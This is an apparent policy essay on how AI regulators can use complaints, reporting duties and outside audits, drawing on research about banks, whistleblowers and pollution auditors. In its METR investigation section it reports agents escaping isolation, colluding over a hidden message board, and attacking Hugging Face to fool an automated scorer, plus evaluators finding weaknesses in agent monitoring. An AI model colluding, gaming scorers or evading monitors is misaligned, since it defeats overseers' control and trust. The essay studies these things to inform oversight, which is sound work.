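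A legal minimum can limit how far complaints displace programmed inspections. Federal law once required the US Food and Drug Administration to inspect every registered drug factory at least once every two years (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*). The agency therefore had to keep visiting factories that nobody had reported, however many complaints arrived. In 2012 Congress replaced the fixed interval with a schedule based on risk. The EU's AI Office has no such minimum for its programmed inspections.

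The draft study by Macher and colleagues also shows that the result of an inspection can depend heavily on the inspector. In more than 14,000 inspections of about 3,700 factories, some investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely, after allowing for differences between factories. Training and experience explained part of the variation. An AI regulator with a few dozen technical staff could easily mistake differences between inspectors for differences in the quality of reports, especially if it assigns its best inspectors to cases in the news.

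The public is poor at spotting technical violations, and this matters more for AI than for oil wells because outsiders cannot see a developer's internal monitoring or access controls. Employees can see them, but OSHA's records suggest that their reports also call for caution. Many of the workers who complained in the 1970s had seen a real problem that broke no rule, and the rules for AI are newer and vaguer.

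Because there are so few frontier AI developers, inspectors have more reason to check a company's other models when they receive a report about one. A company's models often share servers, staff and security procedures, so a failure in one is evidence that the others may have the same problem. Colorado's habit of treating complaints as isolated cases would therefore be a mistake here. The extra checks would also cost less than starting a new inspection at another company.

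Small numbers of inspections also make it hard to learn whether reports are useful. Suppose the true failure rates were the same as in the Denver Post's analysis, 40% after complaints and 13% in general. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a regulator would need about 76 inspections, 38 of each kind, to confirm the gap. At five inspections a year, that would take about 15 years, and by then the technology would be very different. The regulator cannot wait that long, so it will have to judge each report by checking the claims in it.

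Most complaints about pollution come after someone has smelled or breathed it. Regulators can tolerate that when harm builds up slowly and a prompt inspection stops it, but an inspection after a model's weights are stolen cannot get them back. In the kepone case, an insider's warning arrived while there was still time to act, but the agency gave it low priority and lost 11 months. In 1977 OSHA set deadlines of 24 hours for imminent danger and three working days for possible serious hazards, but it had also promised to inspect nearly everything else, and serious complaints still waited. An AI regulator that wants to act on early warnings would have to keep some inspectors free for them, even in months when none arrive.

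## When do reports stop being informative?

The calculations so far assumed fixed hit and false-alarm rates, but both depend on what senders gain or lose by reporting. If the law punishes people for missing a case, they may report everything and leave the regulator to find the few reports that matter. If people lose their jobs for reporting, they may report nothing, and the regulator may mistake their silence for good conduct by the company. Most of the evidence on both failures comes from formal models. The best measurements come from banks, which have had to report suspicious customers for decades.

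### Banks that report too much

US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they think a customer may be laundering money. The government fines banks for failing to report transactions that it later prosecutes as laundering, but not for reporting innocent customers. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows how these incentives can make reports worthless.

In his model, a bank first decides whether to pay for monitoring, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether a transaction is laundering. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. It then chooses how hard to investigate, and if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

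Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and that monitoring gives the right answer 90% of the time. The bank then suspects 180 transactions, of which 90 are laundering and 90 legal. If it reports only those, half of its reports are right, and 10 of the 820 unreported transactions (1.2%) are laundering. We choose costs that keep the numbers simple, so that the government's best choice is to uncover the truth about each transaction with a probability equal to the chance that it is laundering. The government therefore learns the truth about half of the reported transactions and 1.2% of the others, 100 in total, and catches 45 cases of laundering.

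If the bank instead reports all 1,000 transactions, the reports give the government no information. The government again learns the truth about 100 transactions, or 10% of them, but catches only 10 cases, the same as if the bank had reported none.

The size of the fine determines which of these happens. A bank that doesn't report an unsuspicious transaction pays the fine only if the transaction is laundering and the government finds out, which happens about one time in 6,700. The bank stays silent as long as *qiF* is no more than *c*, where *q* is the probability that such a transaction is laundering, *i* is the chance that the government uncovers the truth, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of filing. If filing a report and monitoring a transaction each cost $100, the results are as follows:

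| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transactions | Laundering cases caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Does not monitor | 0 | 10 |
| About $108,000 to $672,000 | Monitors and reports what it suspects | 180 | 45 |
| Above $672,000 | Monitors and reports everything | 1,000 | 10 |

In this model, a more serious crime calls for a lower fine. When laundering does more harm, the government investigates more, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to pay a fine. If the harm rose by 50%, the whole range of fines that work would fall by a third.

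Cheaper reporting can make the problem impossible to solve with fines alone. If filing cost only $10, the fine would have to be about $93,000 to make the bank monitor, but any fine above $67,000 would make it report everything. A fee of $4 per report would be just enough to make some fines work again. Takáts recommends such fees, lower fines, and a period without fines for banks that report well. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole.

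### What happened in the United States, Italy and the Netherlands

American experience partly fits the model. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from deposit-taking banks grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant. FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, complained of "defensive filing" by banks that reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious.

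The timing is less convincing, because FinCEN issued its first fines for neglected reports in 2002, three years after prosecutions peaked, and those fines totaled only $0.1 million that year. Prosecutors may also have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers his remedies as suggestions for debate.

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), a Bank of Italy study, tested the theory with much better data. It followed 736 Italian banks through 2012 and 2013, when the authorities inspected 325 of them, and compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at similar uninspected banks. Inspections increased the number of reports by 18%, mainly where the authorities followed up with disciplinary action. The increase included reports that the authorities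 rated as high-risk, so the banks were not merely adding worthless reports to protect themselves.

The number of useful reports can still rise while the average report becomes less useful. Before inspections, the banks concerned filed an average of 22 reports a quarter, and the authorities rated about 55% of them as high-risk. Afterwards they filed 40, of which about 47% were high-risk, assuming that the study's table swaps two labels, as its other tables suggest. These averages don't include the adjustments behind the 18% figure.

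The second Italian study reaches a gloomier conclusion, but the two studies are easier to reconcile than this suggests. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) used data from 2009 to 2012, after Italy began to rely more on banks' own judgement of risk. They conclude that false reports probably increased and that Italian bankers are "likely to 'cry wolf'". They also infer from their model, without observing it directly, that banks missed fewer cases. If banks began to report weaker suspicions, false reports would rise and missed cases would fall. High-risk reports would also rise, as Gara and colleagues found. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much time the authorities need to sort the extra reports.

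According to a 2009 comparison by Unger and van Waarden, which both Italian studies cite, the same move towards relying on banks' own judgement led to fewer unnecessary reports and better information in the Netherlands, but to more reports without better information in the United States. Gara and colleagues relate the difference to Dutch supervisors' preference for educating banks and American supervisors' reliance on harsh sanctions. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this, but the Dutch case shows that a regulator can learn more from fewer reports.

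Italian banks also grade the risk of each report from 1 to 5, which weakens the assumption in Takáts's model that a report can't convey how strong a suspicion is. The grades are somewhat inflated. Banks rated about 65% of their reports high-risk, while the authorities rated only 50% that way. A regulator could correct for this by checking a sample of reports, and it would learn which companies' grades to trust.

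### When an inspection gives the informant away

Employees often have the opposite incentive, because they can lose their jobs for reporting. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a regulator that relies on one informed person, such as an employee, to say whether a firm is breaking the rules. The regulator can't verify the message, and it announces in advance how often it will inspect firms with and without an accusation. The firm then decides whether to break the rules, and it can threaten to punish the employee if inspectors arrive. The firm never sees the employee's message, only whether an inspection takes place.

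If inspectors come after every accusation by an employee and never otherwise, an inspection proves to the firm that she talked. The firm can keep her silent by threatening a harsh enough punishment, and then no inspectors come. Since the firm never has to carry out the threat, it loses nothing by making it.

With one of the paper's own sets of values, the firm gains 5 by breaking the rules and loses 10 if an inspection catches it. The employee gains 4 from an inspection of a guilty firm if she reported it, and 1 if she did not. The firm loses 20 for each unit of harm it inflicts on her. If inspections follow only from accusations, the firm can silence her by threatening slightly more than 4 units of harm, and it keeps its 5.

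Now suppose the regulator inspects 50% of accused firms and 5.2% of the others. To silence the employee, the firm has to threaten about 4.3 units of harm. Inspectors still come 5.2% of the time, and then the firm loses 10 from the inspection and about 87 from carrying out its threat. Its average loss is 5.2% of 97, or about 5, which cancels its gain from breaking the rules. If it breaks the rules without threatening her, she reports it and it loses 10 half the time, which also averages 5. The firm gains nothing either way, so by assumption it complies.

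Without reports, the regulator would have to inspect half of all firms to achieve the same result. Reports cut this to about one in 20, even though firms can threaten the people who make them.

Ignoring half of the accusations makes an inspection less revealing, but inspecting firms that nobody has accused has a much larger effect here. A regulator that inspected every accused firm would need to inspect 5.4% of unaccused firms instead of 5.2%. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recognise that a government that ignores accusations may appear to be protecting offenders, and suggest that it could act on every accusation. This seems the better choice for an AI regulator that expects few accusations.

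Until 2004, the British panel that reviewed company accounts investigated only after complaints, and it received about four a year. It then began to review between 180 and 270 companies a year on its own initiative, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. One possible reason is that a company's auditor could now complain without an investigation revealing that it had done so. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only an anecdote, partly because accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time.

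### Complaints first, then enforcement

Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, under a single inspection policy, any number of complaints is consistent with any amount of wrongdoing. A regulator that receives no complaints therefore can't tell whether firms are complying or threatening their staff into silence.

The recommended approach is to get employees to complain first and then scale up enforcement. The regulator starts by inspecting enough unaccused firms that employees are willing to speak. It then raises the inspection rates for accused and unaccused firms by the same factor, for example from 18% and 2% to 36% and 4%. Accused firms are still nine times as likely to be inspected, so employees have the same reasons to report or stay silent as before. Any change in complaints must therefore come from a change in firms' behavior. If complaints fall from 30 to 10 per 100 firms, at least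 20 of those firms have stopped breaking the rules.

This test requires many firms, and it takes time because complaints don't change until firms have adjusted to the new policy. With ten AI developers, a fall from three complaints to one could easily be chance. The first half of the advice still applies because it doesn't depend on statistics.

The model also reduces a report to a yes or no, but a tip about an AI developer may be so specific that the inspectors' questions reveal who sent it, even if the company expected a visit. To protect the sender, the regulator has to ask similar questions where it has no tip. The Commission's safety requests of August 2026 may have made it hard to identify any employee whose tip prompted a question, because about ten developers received questions on the same subjects.

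### Severe punishment and lone accusers

Severe punishment can make accusations less credible when several people might accuse the same offender. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) consider a person in power who could abuse several people, each of whom knows only about their own case. A judge convicts him if the reports together make it likely enough that he committed at least one offence. Accusers suffer retaliation if he escapes conviction, and some people may accuse him out of spite.

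When there are two potential accusers and the punishment is severe, the judge convicts the offender only if both report him. He therefore abuses at most one of them. His victim knows that the other person probably has nothing to report, so she expects that if she accuses him, she will be alone, fail and suffer for it. Someone he has not abused has more reason to expect a report from the other person, which makes a false accusation safer. As the punishment grows, the reports become almost uninformative, and the probability of an offence approaches the level of certainty that the judge requires to convict.

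If there is only one potential accuser, severe punishment instead makes her report more informative and offences rarer, because she doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do.

Pei and Strulovici consider several remedies. Lighter punishment makes reports more credible and offences less likely, although those who still commit abuse then have more victims. A reward for a lone accuser compensates for the risk of retaliation, but it costs public money and tempts the accuser and the offender to collude.

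The judge could also consider each alleged offence separately. This removes the need for accusers to coordinate, but it can produce odd results. Suppose the judge convicts when any single offence is at least 55% likely. The judge would convict someone facing one accusation that is 60% likely to be true, but acquit someone facing two independent accusations that are each 50% likely to be true, even though there is a 75% chance that the second person committed at least one offence.

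The model assumes that nobody has hard evidence. The model therefore fits a claim that managers ignored a spoken warning much better than a claim that monitoring was off in March, which a regulator can settle by checking the logs. If an AI regulator waited for a second employee to report before checking them, the first employee would have to guess whether anyone else would speak, and the regulator would have created that problem itself. It would do better to treat each safety claim separately and check it after a single credible report.

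### Colleagues who decline to confirm a report

Protecting whistleblowers may not be enough if the outcome depends on their colleagues. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, makes this argument about Britain's National Health Service, where public inquiries have found about once a decade for 30 years that warnings were ignored and staff were punished. Most reforms have tried to protect whistleblowers, but Ercole argues that they overlook the colleagues who decide whether to confirm a report, ignore it or work against it.

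In the model, a member of staff reports a problem to the managers of an NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals. Each colleague has a rough idea of how serious the problem is and decides whether to support the report. The managers uphold it only if enough colleagues support it. Supporting it takes time and can harm a colleague's career if the managers reject it. Only colleagues who support the report risk having their own conduct investigated as a result.

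Colleagues support the report only if the problem seems at least as serious as

*θ* = [*k* + *φH* + *D* × *s* / (1 − *s*)] / *B*.

Suppose that the effort of giving support is *k* = 1, the expected harm from scrutiny of the colleague's own conduct is *φH* = 4, and a colleague who stayed silent gains *D* = 3 if the managers reject the report. Suppose also that the managers require support from a share *s* = 1/2 of colleagues, and that supporting a justified report earns credit of *B* = 1 per unit of seriousness. Colleagues then support only reports of problems with a seriousness of 8 or more. An amnesty for witnesses removes *φH* and lowers the threshold to 4.

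The whistleblower's punishment does not appear in this formula, so Ercole concludes that employment protection can increase the number of reports without making managers more likely to uphold them. In the model, however, reporting always places some burden on the whistleblower, so an employee who was certain of rejection would stay silent even with full protection. Protection therefore adds reports only from people who see some chance of success, and if they are right about that chance, managers will uphold more reports in total.

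Colleagues can also file complaints against the whistleblower, which leaves managers to weigh competing reports. Ercole cites an employment tribunal's finding that the chairman and three directors of the trust that runs the Countess of Chester Hospital conspired to remove a chief executive who had raised concerns about the board. Such complaints leave documents behind, so in the model a high enough chance of later exposure can deter people from filing them on their own initiative, however confident they are of success. Silence is harder to deter because it leaves no such trace.

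Poor records make the problem worse over time. Suppose new managers inherit a file in which earlier reports are marked "unsubstantiated", with no record of whether anyone investigated them. The managers think it equally likely that the hospital has a good reporting culture, in which 80% of reports are true, or a bad one, in which 20% are. If they believe that their predecessors investigated half of all reports, each "unsubstantiated" entry multiplies the odds of a good culture by two-thirds. After three entries, the probability of a good culture falls from 50% to 23%, even if nobody investigated any of the three reports. Ercole's remedy is to publish what became of each report, and whether harm followed, under the trust's name.

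The model's values are illustrative, since Ercole found no usable data to estimate them from, but the mechanism is plausible for AI developers. An engineer who confirms that her team skipped a test may have signed off on the results herself. Fines under the EU's AI Act fall on the company, so she would probably fear her employer most, and a regulator's promise of amnesty would only partly help. The Commission also has no express power to interview staff about a model, so it may never question her.

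An AI regulator should record whether it investigated a report and found it false or didn't have time to investigate it. This is especially important if its experts serve short terms and leave their files to successors.

### Hostile senders and cheap reports

Measures that protect honest informants also protect dishonest ones. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's wider model, some employees want inspectors to visit an honest firm, and random inspections protect them as much as other employees. Complaints may then outnumber violations, and a fall in complaints may not mean that violations have fallen. Raising both inspection rates in proportion still gives a valid lower bound on the improvement, because it also leaves hostile employees' incentives unchanged.

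Random inspections can also lead honest firms to break the rules. If an inspection is expensive even for a firm that has done nothing wrong, more inspections make compliance less rewarding. A firm that expects an employee to report any violation would be inspected anyway if it broke the rules, so random inspections add to its expenses only when it complies. This is a reason to keep random inspections light where inspectors find nothing suspicious.

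Other agencies have received hostile reports. Former employees and competitors have misled OSHA, for example. But there appears to be no public record of anyone flooding an AI regulator with false reports.

The risk should still grow as language models make plausible reports easier to write. Takáts expected technology to lower the cost of reporting and recommended higher fees in response. Higher fees would suit companies with a duty to report much better than employees or members of the public, who have no such duty and could stay silent. A regulator could instead ask these people for a detail that is easy to provide if the report is true and hard to invent, such as the name of a log or the date of an internal complaint.

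### Designing a reporting duty for AI developers

A bank reports its customers, whereas an AI developer has to report itself. A report may therefore harm the developer far more than the time lost writing it. California's Attorney General, for example, cited OpenAI's own disclosure in a lawsuit. This risk makes developers more likely to stay silent than the banks in Takáts's model. It also weakens his argument for lower fines, which assumes the bank is an honest informant and not the offender.

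Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *P* that an event is a reportable incident, and a report would cost it €10 million in legal risk and bad publicity. If the regulator would otherwise discover the event 10% of the time and the fine for not reporting is €1 billion, the developer reports when *P* exceeds 10%. With a fine of €9 billion, roughly the EU maximum for Alphabet, it reports when *P* exceeds about 1%, and the regulator may receive many trivial reports. But if the chance of discovery is only 1% and the fine is €1 billion, the developer gains nothing by reporting, even when it is certain that the event is reportable.

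The same fine can therefore cause either failure, depending on how likely the regulator is to find out. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is too low to change this developer's behavior even if the regulator were certain to find out. A regulator with few inspectors should probably improve its chances of finding out before it asks for higher fines, for example by requiring developers to keep logs and checking some at random.

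A clear reporting threshold makes it easier to deter missed reports without encouraging unnecessary ones. US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Because a bank knows whether a transaction exceeds that amount, a high fine for missing one gives it no reason to report smaller ones. Criminals can avoid the threshold by splitting a deposit into smaller amounts, so the government added a duty to report anything the bank finds suspicious.

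A similar rule for AI could require developers to report whenever an agent enters a computer system outside its permitted environment, which they can usually determine from logs. By contrast, a developer that must decide whether a model's deception "materially" raised the risk of a catastrophe can find reasons not to report or, if the fine for failing to report is heavy, report every doubtful case. A broad rule would still produce many minor reports, so developers could send those in a regular summary and report only serious events immediately. As with the Italian banks, each report could include a grade for severity and confidence, and the regulator would check a sample of the grades.

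An anonymous channel makes reporting easier for both honest and hostile senders. It also makes reports harder to check unless the regulator can ask follow-up questions, as the EU's whistleblower tool allows. Anonymity can't protect an employee if inspections happen only after reports, because the firm can infer from an inspection that someone reported it.

The retaliation model suggests that financial rewards alone may not end silence. If the employee in the earlier example gained 10 from a successful report instead of 4, and only accusations led to inspections, the firm could threaten slightly more than 10 units of harm. It could make this threat as easily as the smaller one, because the employee would stay silent and the firm would never have to carry it out. In reality, companies can do only limited harm to someone, so a reward larger than the value of a career in AI could still work.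 It would also attract weak claims. Paying only after the regulator confirms a violation reduces that problem, but the employee bears the risk until then.

**Penalties for false reports.** A penalty for knowingly false reports discourages malicious senders, and it should worry honest ones little if the regulator must prove that the sender knew the report was false. Penalizing every report that the regulator can't confirm would be a mistake. In Pei and Strulovici's model, victims hesitate to make accusations because they lose something if the accusation fails, and such a penalty would add to that loss.

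The table compares these choices with some of the measures discussed above. The options in the first six rows reduce one failure but increase the other, while those in the last four mostly avoid this tradeoff.

| Choice | Effect on weak or useless reports | Effect on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer or wider definition of an incident | More | Less |
| Higher fine for failing to report | More | Less, if discovery is likely enough |
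| Fee per report, or more evidence required | Fewer | More, especially among employees and the public |
| Anonymous reporting | More | Less |
| Rewards | More | Less, if larger than the likely retaliation |
| Penalty for unconfirmed reports | Fewer | More |
| Penalty for knowingly false reports | Fewer | Little change |
| Clear rules for what to report | Fewer doubtful reports | Less |
| Grades for severity and confidence | Same number, but easier to sort | Little change |
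| Some inspections without a report | Little change, except for some cover for hostile senders | Less |

For AI, too little reporting looks like a more urgent problem than too much. California's reporting rules would probably have missed all five of the 2026 incidents examined earlier, while no AI regulator has publicly complained of too many reports. Regulators can therefore start with broad but clear duties, protection for employees and a few random inspections, then demand more evidence if sorting reports starts taking time they need for inspections. Starting with strict evidence requirements would be riskier, because a regulator that receives few reports has no easy way to tell how many it has discouraged.

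## Can outside auditors do part of the regulator's checking?

An employee or customer who sends a tip reports whatever they happened to see. An outside auditor agrees in advance on what it may examine, uses a method that other experts can judge, and risks its reputation if its findings are wrong. However, the developer often chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor can lose business by accurately reporting problems.

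Outside audits of frontier developers are almost as new as inspections. The evidence consists of one detailed proposal, the first voluntary agreements, an investigation of an incident, a formal model, and a field experiment on factories in India.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors state how much confidence readers can place in each audit, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Higher levels require more access, time and money.

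| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months; API access to several versions of one system; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | There are no glaring problems in this system | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
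| 2, moderate | Several months; partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions; interviews across departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models; the right to examine any system or decision; internal messages about safety | There are no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
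| 4, very high | Continuous access; logs that reveal tampering; hardware checks; unannounced visits by independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure confidence in the findings, not safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

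At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't test. At level 2, they rely mainly on direct evidence, such as repeating some of the company's own evaluations and checking that the model they are testing is the one customers use. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. This limits how far such an audit can replace an inspection, because regulators most need to inspect developers that have something to hide.

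Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and governments began to invest heavily. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but even at the low end, yearly level 2 audits of ten developers would cost $10 million a year, as much as the American testing centre's annual appropriation.

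The proposal has 48 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and staff of METR and two other evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce. Some authors would therefore gain work if governments adopted the proposal. The number of authors overstates the support for it, because only the lead author, Miles Brundage, necessarily endorses every claim.

In their own proposal, Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. They want a separate body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who will fund the evaluators and what their business model will be, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

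### Audits by law and by promise

Illinois is due to require annual independent audits from 2028. A fixed yearly audit gives some of the benefits of commitment because it takes place even when nobody suspects a problem. California's registry of AI auditors is meant to let officials and customers see who offers such audits. Neither measure guarantees good audits, so both states would still need a way to check the auditors' work.

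Voluntary arrangements have moved faster. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with some of the access employees have.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

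METR's arrangement looks more independent. By 15 October, six METR employees had computers, office space and roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to these as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

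Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If a reviewer needs permission to publish, readers can't tell whether a missing report means the review is unfinished or the company disliked the findings.

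OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

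Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says that the partners are credible and that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but that the programme does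 not meet Altman's pledge.

The rule about employees matters most to a regulator. An employee who knows the company will hear about a conversation has the same reason to stay silent as one whose report would trigger an immediate inspection. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

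METR's access at Anthropic seems to go beyond assurance level 2 in some respects, but it falls short of level 3 because METR is not allowed to examine model architecture. OpenAI's programme falls further short of level 3, which would include access to internal messages about safety and interviews with any relevant employee.

Evaluators have nevertheless produced results that a regulator could use. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR did similar work at Anthropic in March and also found new weaknesses. It has also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. A regulator that only requested documents would probably not have found the weaknesses in the monitoring systems, because the developers did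 not know about them.

The agreements may also make it harder for the AI Office to appoint independent experts. It must consider their recent contracts with developers, and several of the best-known evaluators now work inside the companies it supervises.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a useful test of what outside auditors can establish. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. That is at most 18 staff-days on site, less than a tenth of the 200-day inspection in the earlier examples. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI.

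METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July.

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the unauthorised message board that the agents had used to communicate, and on transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

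To check whether the larger set was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Inspectors could use the same test, because it compares one record with another instead of relying on the company's assurance. The test is less reliable if the company or the agents could have altered both records. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, but it couldn't rule this out.

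METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve as set. They appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. No outsider could have worked out these details from the damage at Hugging Face.

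The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so METR used AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it on purpose.

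OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

METR also admits that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but the admission shows that refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent, because METR still needs developers to give it access.

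A regulator could reasonably accept METR's account of how the agents cooperated and spend its own time on what the agreement left out. METR did not examine the message boards that agents had used during training since May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, or whether they had used the same board to attack other targets. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. The regulator would still need to find out who at OpenAI saw the earlier warning signs, why nobody stopped the agents, and whether the fixes work. It could start by demanding the monitoring alerts from May to July and the staff's responses to them.

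METR has called for broader investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's fixes address those causes. It acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a new system over two years by randomly assigning 233 of 473 plants to it, while the others continued as before.

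The new system assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose them. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of actually taking measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings (back-checking). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke), but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the worst polluters cutting the most.

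Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more accurately under the new one. This suggests the problem was the incentives, not a shortage of honest auditors. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy for AI, since a levy on ten developers could pay for ten audits. Random assignment would be harder because auditors such as Apollo and Goodfire have different specialities, so a regulator would have to draw from the few qualified to check a particular claim. Back-checks would also be harder. An engineer can measure a chimney again with the same instrument, but a developer may update or withdraw a model soon after the audit, so the regulator would need the developer to keep the version that the auditor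 tested.

Current practice is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their evaluators, and Anthropic pays at least one of them. METR avoids the payment problem by taking no fee, but it still needs the developer's invitation. The AI Office could move closer to the new system by appointing and paying experts itself, as Article 92 allows.

### Why a bounty for each violation fails

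A government could instead reward auditors for finding violations. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how this can fail. It models a proposed "regulatory market", in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet those targets. Private organisations would have a similar role in assessing developers under the American FRONTIER Act.

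In the model, each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. These cost 1 and detect an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a regulator that doesn't invest detects nothing. AI companies see this choice before deciding whether to develop safely. In the case that matters most, they do so if and only if their regulator has invested.

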